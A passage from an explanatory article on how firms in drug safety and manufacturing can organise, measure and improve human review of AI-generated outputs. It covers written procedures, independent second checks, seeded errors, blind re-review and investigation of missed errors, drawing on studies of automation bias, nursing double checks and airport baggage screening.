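Even if it did, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with almost three decades of practice probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the tool. Feedback or a change in workload might correct a lapse of attention, whereas a real loss of skill calls for retraining.

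### Regular work without the tool

The usual proposal is to have people work without AI from time to time. Experts quoted by The Decoder after the endoscopy study called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring.

After the AI tool arrived, the Polish doctors still performed 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the study without it, yet their unaided detection was lower than before. Unaided work may still be useful. Detection might have fallen further without it, and the study describes no feedback that would have told the doctors what they had missed. None of the studies cited here compared people who kept up unaided work with people who didn't. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order.

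In drug safety, unaided work takes so little time that other benefits are enough to justify it. A reviewer who classifies 20 reports a month without the AI's proposals spends about 80 minutes on them, and the firm gets a current measure of how accurate its staff are on their own. The work also prepares the department for tool outages. CIOMS wants the firm's business continuity plan to cover AI in critical drug-safety processes, and such a plan is of little use if nobody can still do the work by hand. Reviewers should see the settled answers afterwards, since practice without feedback may only reinforce their mistakes.

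New recruits need more than 20 reports a month. CIOMS expects automation to take over much of the routine work, and warns that this may leave departments with fewer and less experienced staff, as offshoring has done. People learned to recognize serious cases by working on those routine ones. A recruit who has only ever confirmed the tool's proposals has no unaided skill to preserve, so it would be prudent to start recruits without the tool and show them its proposals only after they pass the unaided part of the test.

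A large department could also test the remedy by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to monthly unaided work with feedback, leaving the other half's routine unchanged, and comparing the two groups' results when they requalify a year later.

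## Writing the review procedure

Even a well-trained reviewer needs a written procedure that gives them the authority, documents and time to do the job. Drug manufacturers must also follow the procedures they write. Among other failures at Purolea, the FDA noted that the quality unit had not ensured that procedures were "established or followed".

Many firms have yet to write such rules for AI. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at an online discussion of GMP records. Only 16 per cent said their organisation used AI or automation for these records with formal governance and human review, and about half had not started using it.

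### Who may accept or refuse an output

The procedure should name the roles that may accept each kind of output, and state that these people can refuse one without asking permission. This keeps outputs from being accepted by people who can't judge them, or by people who can but have no power to hold up the work. An inspector can compare the names on accepted outputs with the training files, then ask a reviewer about the last output they refused. If a production manager reversed every refusal, reviewers don't have the authority in practice that the procedure gives them.

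Procedures often make the reviewer answerable for the accuracy of the decision. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

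However, when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional airline pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of AI-assisted hiring in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them several separate ratings instead of one overall score did.

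Accountability may help most when people expect someone to examine their decisions and don't already feel responsible for them. Most quality and safety staff probably already feel responsible, so adding a statement of responsibility above the signature is unlikely to change much. Having a supervisor regularly go through a few decisions with each reviewer, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the tool, is more likely to help.

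### Which documents the reviewer must open

The procedure should list the source documents for each task, such as the full hospital letter for a case report or the customer's original emails for a complaint. Otherwise, a reviewer may check the tool's answer against the tool's own summary.

An instruction to "verify the output" is too vague. Skitka's final report to NASA describes an experiment with 144 students, also published as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000). The students used the same simulation and fallible aid as in her other experiment. In training, some were told they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and others were told they must. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the stricter training nor the prompt significantly reduced errors.

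A third group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 among students who had learned only that they could check. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

A procedure can instead ask a question that the reviewer can answer only from the source, such as "On which page does the letter say whether the patient stayed in hospital?" An inspector can tell that nobody checked the source if the system's log shows that nobody opened the letter before approving the case. Sometimes the inspector will find that reviewers don't have access to the folder containing the letter.

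### What to record

Many forms require a reason only when the reviewer changes the output, which makes agreeing the quicker choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Whatever they decide, reviewers should therefore record the passage that supports their decision and where it is. If that takes 20 seconds per case, it adds 40 minutes to a day of 120 cases. Keeping this record discourages approval without reading and helps an investigator work out later whether a mistake began with the tool or the person. Hotha (2026), in *FDA's First cGMP Enforcement Action On AI Misuse In Drug Manufacturing*, advises firms to document which tool they used and why, what it produced,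 who reviewed the output and what they changed. Firms should also keep the tool's version number and the unedited output, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct the changes.

An inspector should be suspicious if dozens of agreements contain the same sentence.

### When a second person looks

A second reviewer can reliably catch what the first missed only if the two don't tend to miss the same things. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors and the first reviewer catches 70. An equally good second reviewer, whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would catch 21 of the remaining 30 and leave nine.

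A second reviewer who sees the same AI output and the first reviewer's approval is not independent in this sense. If the AI summary omits the hospital stay, both reviewers start without that information. The approval also supports the AI's answer, so a second reviewer who disagrees has to contradict a colleague as well as the tool. Both reviewers may also make less effort because they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. The file would then show two signatures, although the second reviewer might have caught only three of the remaining 30 errors.

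The student experiment compared 48 people flying alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Both members of a pair relied on the same aid. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, much as a second reviewer usually has their own queue.

Much of the other evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before giving it to a patient. These studies did not involve AI. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checkers do better than one.

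*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, has since tested separate checks by 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared simulated doses containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs, with each nurse in a pair checking everything separately. The last column of the table, calculated from the single-check figures, shows what two nurses would catch if their misses were unrelated.

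| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by two | Expected from two unrelated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The experienced pairs came close to the expected figure, which is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot. Among the less experienced nurses, a second checker did not significantly improve detection. There was evidence of social loafing, as their detection was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The separate checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

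Nurses rarely do independent checks in everyday work. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the observed doses, but only 36 received an independent one. In 3,296 cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, and these checks had no measurable benefit over a single check. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

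When the rules left the choice to nurses, however, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for doses they chose to double-check. The study was observational, so the difference may have arisen because more careful nurses asked for more checks. A second check may also work better when somebody has a reason to want one. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* mentions a hospital evaluation, covering 4,417 children over 40 months, in which errors did not increase after mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines ended.

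Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. They recommend reserving mandatory checks for higher-risk situations, defining independence clearly, and providing enough staff. They caution that documenting a second check does not show that it was independent or attentive, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

In drug safety, an independent second check would mean giving the second reviewer the source document and the question, but neither the AI's proposal nor the first reviewer's answer. The two reviewers then compare their answers. The procedure could require this check for "non-serious" cases involving a newly launched drug and allow any reviewer to request it for others. At four minutes a case, checking one case in ten this way adds 48 minutes of work for every 120 cases. An inspector can ask to see the second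 reviewer's screen. The check is not independent if the screen shows the first approval or if second approvals routinely follow within seconds.

The law may require a second approval anyway. For example, the quality unit must approve a manufacturing procedure after a department has approved it. The second approval establishes who has authority over the document, but the firm shouldn't count it as an independent check in its risk assessment.

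### How many outputs a reviewer may handle

A limit on workload is meant to prevent bulk approval before a deadline. The evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on automation is inconsistent. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, some researchers have found that time pressure increases reliance, while others have found that it reduces it. The effect may vary with the task.

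There is better evidence that pressure leads people to skip checks altogether. Zhao and colleagues list high workload, time pressure and interruptions among the reasons nurses omit double checks. None of these studies tested a cap on AI outputs reviewed per shift, and the clauses on human operators in the EU's draft Annex 22 don't set one.

The firm therefore has to work out its own limit on cases per reviewer per shift. It can time careful reviewers as they read the sources, and allow for breaks and other duties. If a case takes six minutes and a shift has six hours for review, the limit is 60 cases. A limit in minutes is fairer when some cases are a short email and others a 12-page letter.

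The procedure must also specify what happens when more cases arrive than the limit allows. A supervisor might bring in another qualified reviewer or move low-risk outputs to a documented sampling scheme. Without this provision, staff will probably ignore the limit the first time a 15-day deadline approaches. An inspector can compare each person's daily approvals with the limit, especially for the days just before deadlines.

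### Whom to ask, and who can stop the tool

A reviewer who is unsure and has nobody to ask may simply accept the tool's answer. The procedure should name a contact for each kind of question, such as a physician for whether an event is medically important or an engineer for what a pump fault could do. It should also specify what to do while waiting for an answer. In drug safety, a sensible default is to treat the case as serious, because the 15-day reporting period keeps running. An inspector can ask to see recent questions and how long the answers took. If a department has handled thousands of cases in a year without recording a single question, reviewers probably don't use the contacts in practice.

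Someone must also have the power to stop the tool, or staff may keep using it after they have noticed a pattern of errors. A speaker in Anderson's article says that supervisors and the key people who regularly work with an AI system should control it. That makes sense for restarting a tool, but a reviewer on the night shift shouldn't have to wait for a supervisor before stopping it. Any reviewer could be allowed to suspend it for their own type of case, while a named manager decides whether to suspend it everywhere. Before restarting the tool, the firm should find the cause of the errors and recheck the outputs it may have affected.

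An inspector can ask the night-shift reviewer to explain how to stop the tool and how the work would continue without it. If the department couldn't meet its deadlines without the tool, people will be reluctant to stop it.

### A model procedure for AI-drafted manufacturing documents

For documents drafted with AI, BioPharm International (2026) calls for controlled source material, qualified review, quality unit approval, version history and evidence that someone checked the final record before use. The procedure below builds on these controls and applies to specifications, procedures and master production records.

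1. **Request.** The author records the purpose of the document, the tool and its version, and the instructions given to it. Contractors who draft documents for the firm do the same.
2. **Requirements list.** Before anyone sees a draft, a qualified GMP specialist lists what the document must contain and what other work the firm must complete before it sells the product. The specialist works from the regulations and the product's technical file, without AI.
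3. **Draft.** The tool works from approved source documents, and the firm keeps its unedited output.
4. **Department review.** A reviewer who knows the process compares the draft with the list and traces every limit and instruction to its source. The reviewer records where each item on the list appears in the draft, or that it is missing.
5. **Independent check.** For specifications and master records, a second person derives the critical limits from the sources without seeing the draft or the first review. The two reviewers resolve any differences in writing.
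6. **Quality unit decision.** An authorised member of the quality unit approves or rejects the document. They open the process validation report and enter its number. Until there is a completed report, they may approve the document only for validation batches, and the firm may not distribute the product.
7. **Workload and doubts.** Each reviewer handles at most two documents a day (an illustrative limit) and takes questions to a named specialist. The document stays out of use until the specialist has answered.
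8. **Stopping and changes.** Any reviewer may suspend the tool for a type of document, and the head of the quality unit decides when to resume. A change in the process, the regulations or the tool triggers a new review of the documents it affects.

Only some of these steps would have exposed the missing process validation at Purolea.

| Step | Would it have exposed the gap? |
|---|---|
| 2. Requirements list | Yes, if a qualified person wrote it |
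| 4. Department review | Yes, with the list; probably not by reading the draft alone |
| 5. Independent check | Probably not, because it tests the limits in the document |
| 6. Quality unit decision | Yes, because nobody could have entered a report number |

Step 6 is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on the approver remembering the requirement. Even an owner who had never heard of process validation would have had to ask why the form required a report number. But someone with GMP knowledge must design the form. If Purolea's owner had asked her AI agent to write the requirements list and the form, both might have had the same gap as the original documents.

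A small firm without that knowledge could hire a consultant to write both before it starts drafting with AI. The firm would then have to follow the procedure, and Purolea was already releasing batches without the record review the law requires.

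## Measuring whether the review works

A firm can follow a good procedure exactly and still not know whether its reviewers notice wrong outputs. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, is not enough to tell, though many managers will look at it first because the software counts it automatically. An excellent review and a poor one can have the same override rate. Suppose two drug-safety departments each process 10,000 case reports, and every change their reviewers make is right.

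| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 25% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 300 |

In the symbols of the earlier formula for remaining errors, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

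The firm knows only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce the same number. If Department B's reviewers caught no errors and changed 1 per cent of the correct outputs, its override rate would still be just under 1 per cent.

Stockton and colleagues want firms to monitor how often reviewers change or add information. They advise finding out what the rate means before acting on it, since it could justify more training or more autonomy for the tool. A supervisor also has a reason to look at a reviewer's cases if that reviewer changes 0.2 per cent of outputs while colleagues on the same queue change 1 per cent.

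### Catch rate and false-override rate

The firm measures the review itself with two rates, both calculated from the outputs that reviewers see. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs that they change.

A correction counts only if the new answer is right, so a reviewer who replaces one wrong drug code with another has not caught the error.

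The firm's records show what reviewers changed, but not how many outputs were wrong before review. The firm can get that number by planting errors, by having someone re-review a sample without seeing the AI's output, or, for some cases, by waiting for later outcomes.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that the firm places among real ones. If reviewers catch 45 of 60, their catch rate is 75 per cent, but another 60 seeds would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

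[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 45 out of 60, the interval runs from about 63 to 84 per cent. The firm needs roughly four times as many seeds to halve the interval's width.

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
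| 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% |
| 180 of 240 | 75% | 69–80% |

The interval accounts only for random variation. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than the tool's own, reviewers may catch real errors at a rate well below the interval.

The firm should also insert some old cases that the tool got right. These show how often reviewers wrongly override the tool, and they stop reviewers from assuming that the tool is wrong on any case they recognise as planted.

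### Blind re-review

A firm can use blind re-review to look for real errors rather than planted ones. It draws a random sample of finished cases and has an assessor review each one without seeing the AI's output or the original reviewer's decision. A third person settles any disagreement. The firm then compares the final answer with the AI's output and the original reviewer's decision.

If the assessor finds no errors in 300 decisions, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the error rate is about 1 per cent, by the rule of three. There could therefore still be up to about 100 errors in 10,000 cases.

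A plain random sample gives little information about the catch rate. If the tool is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a sample of 300 contains only about six errors. The sample is more useful for measuring false overrides. If reviewers wrongly changed three of the other 294 outputs, the rate is 1 per cent, with an interval from about 0.3 to 3 per cent.

To estimate the catch rate, the firm can have the assessor re-review every override and a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. The re-reviewed overrides show how many errors the reviewers caught, and the sample provides an estimate of how many they missed:

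catch rate ≈ errors caught ÷ (errors caught + estimated errors missed)

In Department B, about nine of 300 accepted outputs would be wrong. That scales to 297 missed errors among all 9,900 accepted outputs, for a catch rate of 100 ÷ 397, or 25 per cent. In Department A, the assessor would find no errors. By the rule of three, there could still be about 100 missed errors among all its accepted outputs, so the firm could claim only that its reviewers catch at least half. To claim that they catch at least 90 per cent, it would need more than 2,000 re-reviews with no missed errors, which would take over 130 hours at four minutes each.

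Seeding gives a precise catch rate for much less work than the re-review, and the re-review shows whether that rate holds for real errors. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the seeded errors but the re-review suggests they catch half of the real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy.

A re-review may also turn up a serious, unexpected case that the company never reported. The company must then report it straight away.

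### Later outcomes

Some missed errors are discovered later, such as when a hospital's follow-up letter shows that a patient was admitted, an engineer finds a fault in a returned pump, or a pharmacist complains about glass in a vial. The firm can trace each case back to the AI's output and the reviewer's decision. It should count an error as missed only if the evidence was available at the time of the review, since a reviewer could not have known about a letter that had not arrived.

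A firm cannot calculate a catch rate from outcomes, because many errors have no visible consequence and go unnoticed. Outcomes are most useful for finding kinds of error that the firm had not thought to seed.

### Sixty seeds or six hundred: the airport precedent

Airports have long planted fake threats in routine baggage screening, and many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The X-ray machine inserts a recorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the machine inserted it. Like reviewers of AI outputs, screeners look for rare problems among many harmless items, although they are not checking an AI's answers.

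*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest analysis. It covers four years of records from one European airport, with 1.2 million inserted threat images and 728 screeners. The target insertion rate was 2.9 per cent of bags.

They first examined how many images it takes to tell strong screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is generally enough for comparing groups, but scores that can lead to compulsory retraining should have a reliability of at least 0.8. On average over the four years, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per person, and 0.8 required 214.

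The number of images required rose over time because screeners detected more of them and their scores clustered near the maximum. In the last six months, reaching 0.8 required 324 images, and more than 80 per cent of screeners had seen fewer than that. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent.

They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of images. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has:

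new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

If 100 images give 0.7, then 200 give about 0.82. A drug-safety reviewer who handles 120 cases a day, 2 per cent of them seeded errors, would see 100 seeded errors in about 42 working days and 214 in about 89. Case reports may need a different number, because it depends on how much the reviewers differ from one another. Still, 20 seeded errors per person would be a poor basis for deciding who needs retraining. A department can judge its review as a whole much sooner by pooling everyone's results.

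The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in these tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score. The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. Screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted images.

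One suspicion was that the inserted images looked fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) by showing 83 professional screeners 600 such images, with and without the threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by about ten points. This suggests that people choosing seeded errors should worry less about small signs of artificiality and more about whether the cases are as long and messy as real ones.

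### Whether seeding also improves detection

Because people miss rare targets more often, adding targets might make them more alert. Detection of inserted images at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had just learned to recognize the images.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was much more common, and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Seeded hospital stays might therefore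 help reviewers spot other missed hospital stays but not missed convulsions.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had a more disappointing result. Young volunteers searched simulated scans in pairs, as radiologists do in the Australian state of Victoria, or alone with many extra scans that always contained a target. The extra scans raised the share of scans with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the more realistic of two experiments, people shown the extra scans found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and were not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work on seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and false alarms rose as well.

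Seeding a few known cases into reviewers' normal work may hardly change how they behave. In a study of breast screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers did this at a practice with 14 radiologists. The share of scans showing cancer rose from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, which the researchers thought too small a change to affect detection. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed more cancers in this routine work than in a laboratory session where cancers were common, which is a good reason not to rely on a qualification test alone.

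A firm therefore has to decide whether it is seeding mainly to measure performance or to improve detection. Seeding at 1 or 2 per cent probably gives a measurement close to ordinary performance. Much higher rates might improve detection, but with more false overrides and a measurement that no longer reflects ordinary work. All of these experiments used images, so their results apply better to inspecting vials than to reading letters.

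### Keeping seeds out of regulated records

After a screener finds an inserted threat at the airport, the machine removes it and the screener examines the real bag again. Seeding a regulated record in this way would be dangerous. If a planted "non-serious" stayed in a live case, the company could miss a legal deadline. A firm should therefore leave the AI's output on live cases alone and insert complete copies of closed cases instead. For case reports and complaints, the steps might be:

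1. The department's quality staff approve a written plan before anyone creates a seed.
2. Someone outside the review team copies closed cases on which the tool was wrong, and some on which it was right. They remove the patients' identities, update the dates and give each copy a number from a reserved range.
3. Technical staff test that the system cannot send a case with a reserved number to the safety database, to the authorities or into the data for retraining the tool. They also check that duplicate-detection software does not expose the copies.
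4. The copies appear in the ordinary queue. Once the reviewer has decided, the screen reveals that the case was a copy and shows the settled answer.
5. The system stores the decision in a separate test log, and leaves copies out of the department's case counts.
6. Every day, someone checks that the number of copies removed matches the number inserted. If one is missing, seeding stops until they find it.

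The reviewers should know that seeding happens, as the airport's screeners do, but not which cases are copies. The copies count towards the daily workload limit. If 2 per cent of a reviewer's 120 daily cases are copies with seeded errors and another 2 per cent are correct copies, reviewing all the copies takes about 20 minutes.

Reviewers will come to recognise old seeds. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its threat images each year. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S does not mention seeding, but its rules for testing models include recording which test data the firm has used, when and how often, which would be useful for seeds too. The draft also discourages test data made by generative AI, and seeds written by a chatbot would raise the same doubt about whether they resemble real errors.

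This method works poorly for batch release. The person releasing a batch may know that an invented batch is not in the warehouse, and planting an error in a genuine batch record would falsify it. A firm can instead use copied records in a separate training system and rely on blind re-review for the real ones. No one should put a cracked vial into a batch intended for patients either, but inspectors can examine test vials in a separate run.

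### Testing the tool and the reviewer together before launch

The firm can take its first measurements before the tool goes live. When a system supports a human decision, CIOMS recommends evaluating the person and the AI as a team, though it acknowledges that experience with such studies in drug safety is limited. Participants should have the same qualifications as the eventual users, and the study should include enough of them to show how much individuals differ.

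One workable design splits the reviewers into two groups and the test cases into two sets. The first group reviews the first set without the AI tool and the second set with it, and the second group does the reverse. Every case then gets decisions both with and without AI, and no reviewer sees the same case twice. Before the test, the firm writes down which result it will accept.

Suppose reviewers alone miss 10 per cent of serious cases, the tool alone misses 6 per cent, and the two together miss 7 per cent. One of the comparisons CIOMS suggests is between the new process and the old one, and here the new process is better. But the reviewers and the tool together miss slightly more cases than the tool alone, so the firm should look at the reviewers' false overrides before launch. CIOMS also suggests checking whether users can readily spot errors in the tool's output.

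As in the qualification test, errors will be more frequent than in real work, which can make the reviewers look better than they are. The choice of cases can do the same for the tool. If the firm collects its rare cases with a keyword search, it will tend to leave out the ones with unusual wording, which are also hard for the tool to find. CIOMS warns that this may overstate the share of cases the tool finds. The firm should treat the result as a probable upper limit and start seeding at a low rate as soon as the tool is in use.

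### Deciding when to act

The firm should choose its measures in advance, as CIOMS advises. It should also decide in advance how it will respond to each result, because a manager with a backlog can easily explain away a bad number later. The values below are illustrative.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A reviewer's interval for catching wrong "non-serious" proposals lies wholly below 80% | Practice on the errors missed; a second person checks the reviewer's cases until the rate recovers |
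| A reviewer misses a seeded death or life-threatening event | Discussion the same day; recheck of that reviewer's recent cases |
| The department's false-override rate exceeds 2% | Re-review of all overrides; clearer criteria |
| Reviewers catch more than 90% of seeds | Replacement of the easiest seeds |
| Blind re-review finds more errors than the risk assessment allows | Fuller review, or suspension of the tool for that type of case |

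If reviewers must catch 80 per cent of seeded errors, one who catches 45 of 60 has not clearly failed, because the confidence interval reaches 84 per cent. The firm should collect more results. If the reviewer catches only 40, the interval runs from 54 to 77 per cent, entirely below the required rate, and the firm should act.

Chance will also produce some false alarms. A department that checks 20 reviewers every quarter will flag about two of them a year even if all 20 are exactly at the required rate. A second round of seeds can identify these false alarms. For missed deaths, waiting for statistical certainty would be irresponsible, so the table sets the threshold for action at a single miss.

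The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A drug or device firm would probably do better to use only training, because reviewers whose pay depends on seeds have a reason to hunt for them and warn one another.

### What to recheck after a model update

Under the draft annex, a firm should evaluate whether any change to the model, the system or the surrounding process calls for a new test, and should justify a decision not to run one. CIOMS gives the example of keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and running it after every change. Running the same set every week could also reveal changes the vendor did not announce. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the firm should compare error rates instead of exact text.

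These checks concern the tool, but an update can also weaken the review. Suppose the old version made 40 errors on 1,000 known cases and the new one makes 25, of which 15 are on cases that the old version got right. The new version is better overall, yet most of its errors are ones the reviewers have never practised on. Besides updating its training cases, retesting its reviewers and rechecking the tool's confidence figures, the firm should therefore:

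- sort the new errors by type and revise the seeds to match;
- check whether the threshold for "undecided" still makes sense;
- start a new count of seeds caught, because pooling old and new results could hide a fall;
- re-review more cases for the first few weeks, beginning with the types the update affects.

Estimating how many of the tool's "serious" flags are right also requires a new sample for each version. CIOMS explains that the sample is made up of cases one version flagged, and another version will flag different ones.

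Regulators in the US, Canada and Britain have described a plan for medical-device software that sets out changes in advance, explains how each will be tested and assesses its risks. CIOMS thinks the same principles might suit drug safety. A firm that adopted them could include these checks of the reviewers in its plan.

### Investigating a missed error

Suppose a blind re-review finds that a reviewer confirmed the tool's "non-serious" rating for a patient who had spent two nights in hospital. If the investigation ends with "human error, reviewer retrained", the screen, workload and tool stay the same, and the next reviewer may make the same mistake.

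The investigator can begin by reopening the case as the reviewer saw it, in the same version of the software. Perhaps the hospital stay was on page three, below four highlighted passages about a rash. The log may show that this was the reviewer's 118th case of the day and was open for 11 seconds. The reviewer can describe anything the log doesn't show, such as a supervisor's request to clear the queue by five o'clock.

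The investigator should then find out whether other people would have missed it too. A copy of the case can go to ten colleagues among their ordinary seeds. If six of them also confirm "non-serious", retraining one person will not solve the problem. If all ten catch it, there is more reason to look at the original reviewer's training, earlier results and workload that day. After the airport's covert tests, its quality staff similarly discussed the outcome with the screeners and reviewed the recorded X-ray image to judge how hard the item had been to see.

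The firm also needs to explain the tool's mistake. If page three was a poor scan that the software could not read, other letters from the same hospital may have the same fault. The firm should then recheck the cases that came with those letters, as it would check other batches after a manufacturing fault.

The firm should match the remedy to the cause. For the unreadable scan, it could make the tool return "undecided" whenever it cannot read a page. For the 11-second review, it could enforce the workload limit and bring in another reviewer before deadlines. It can then seed a few errors of the same kind over the following months and check whether the share of reviewers who catch them is higher than the four in ten who caught the copy.
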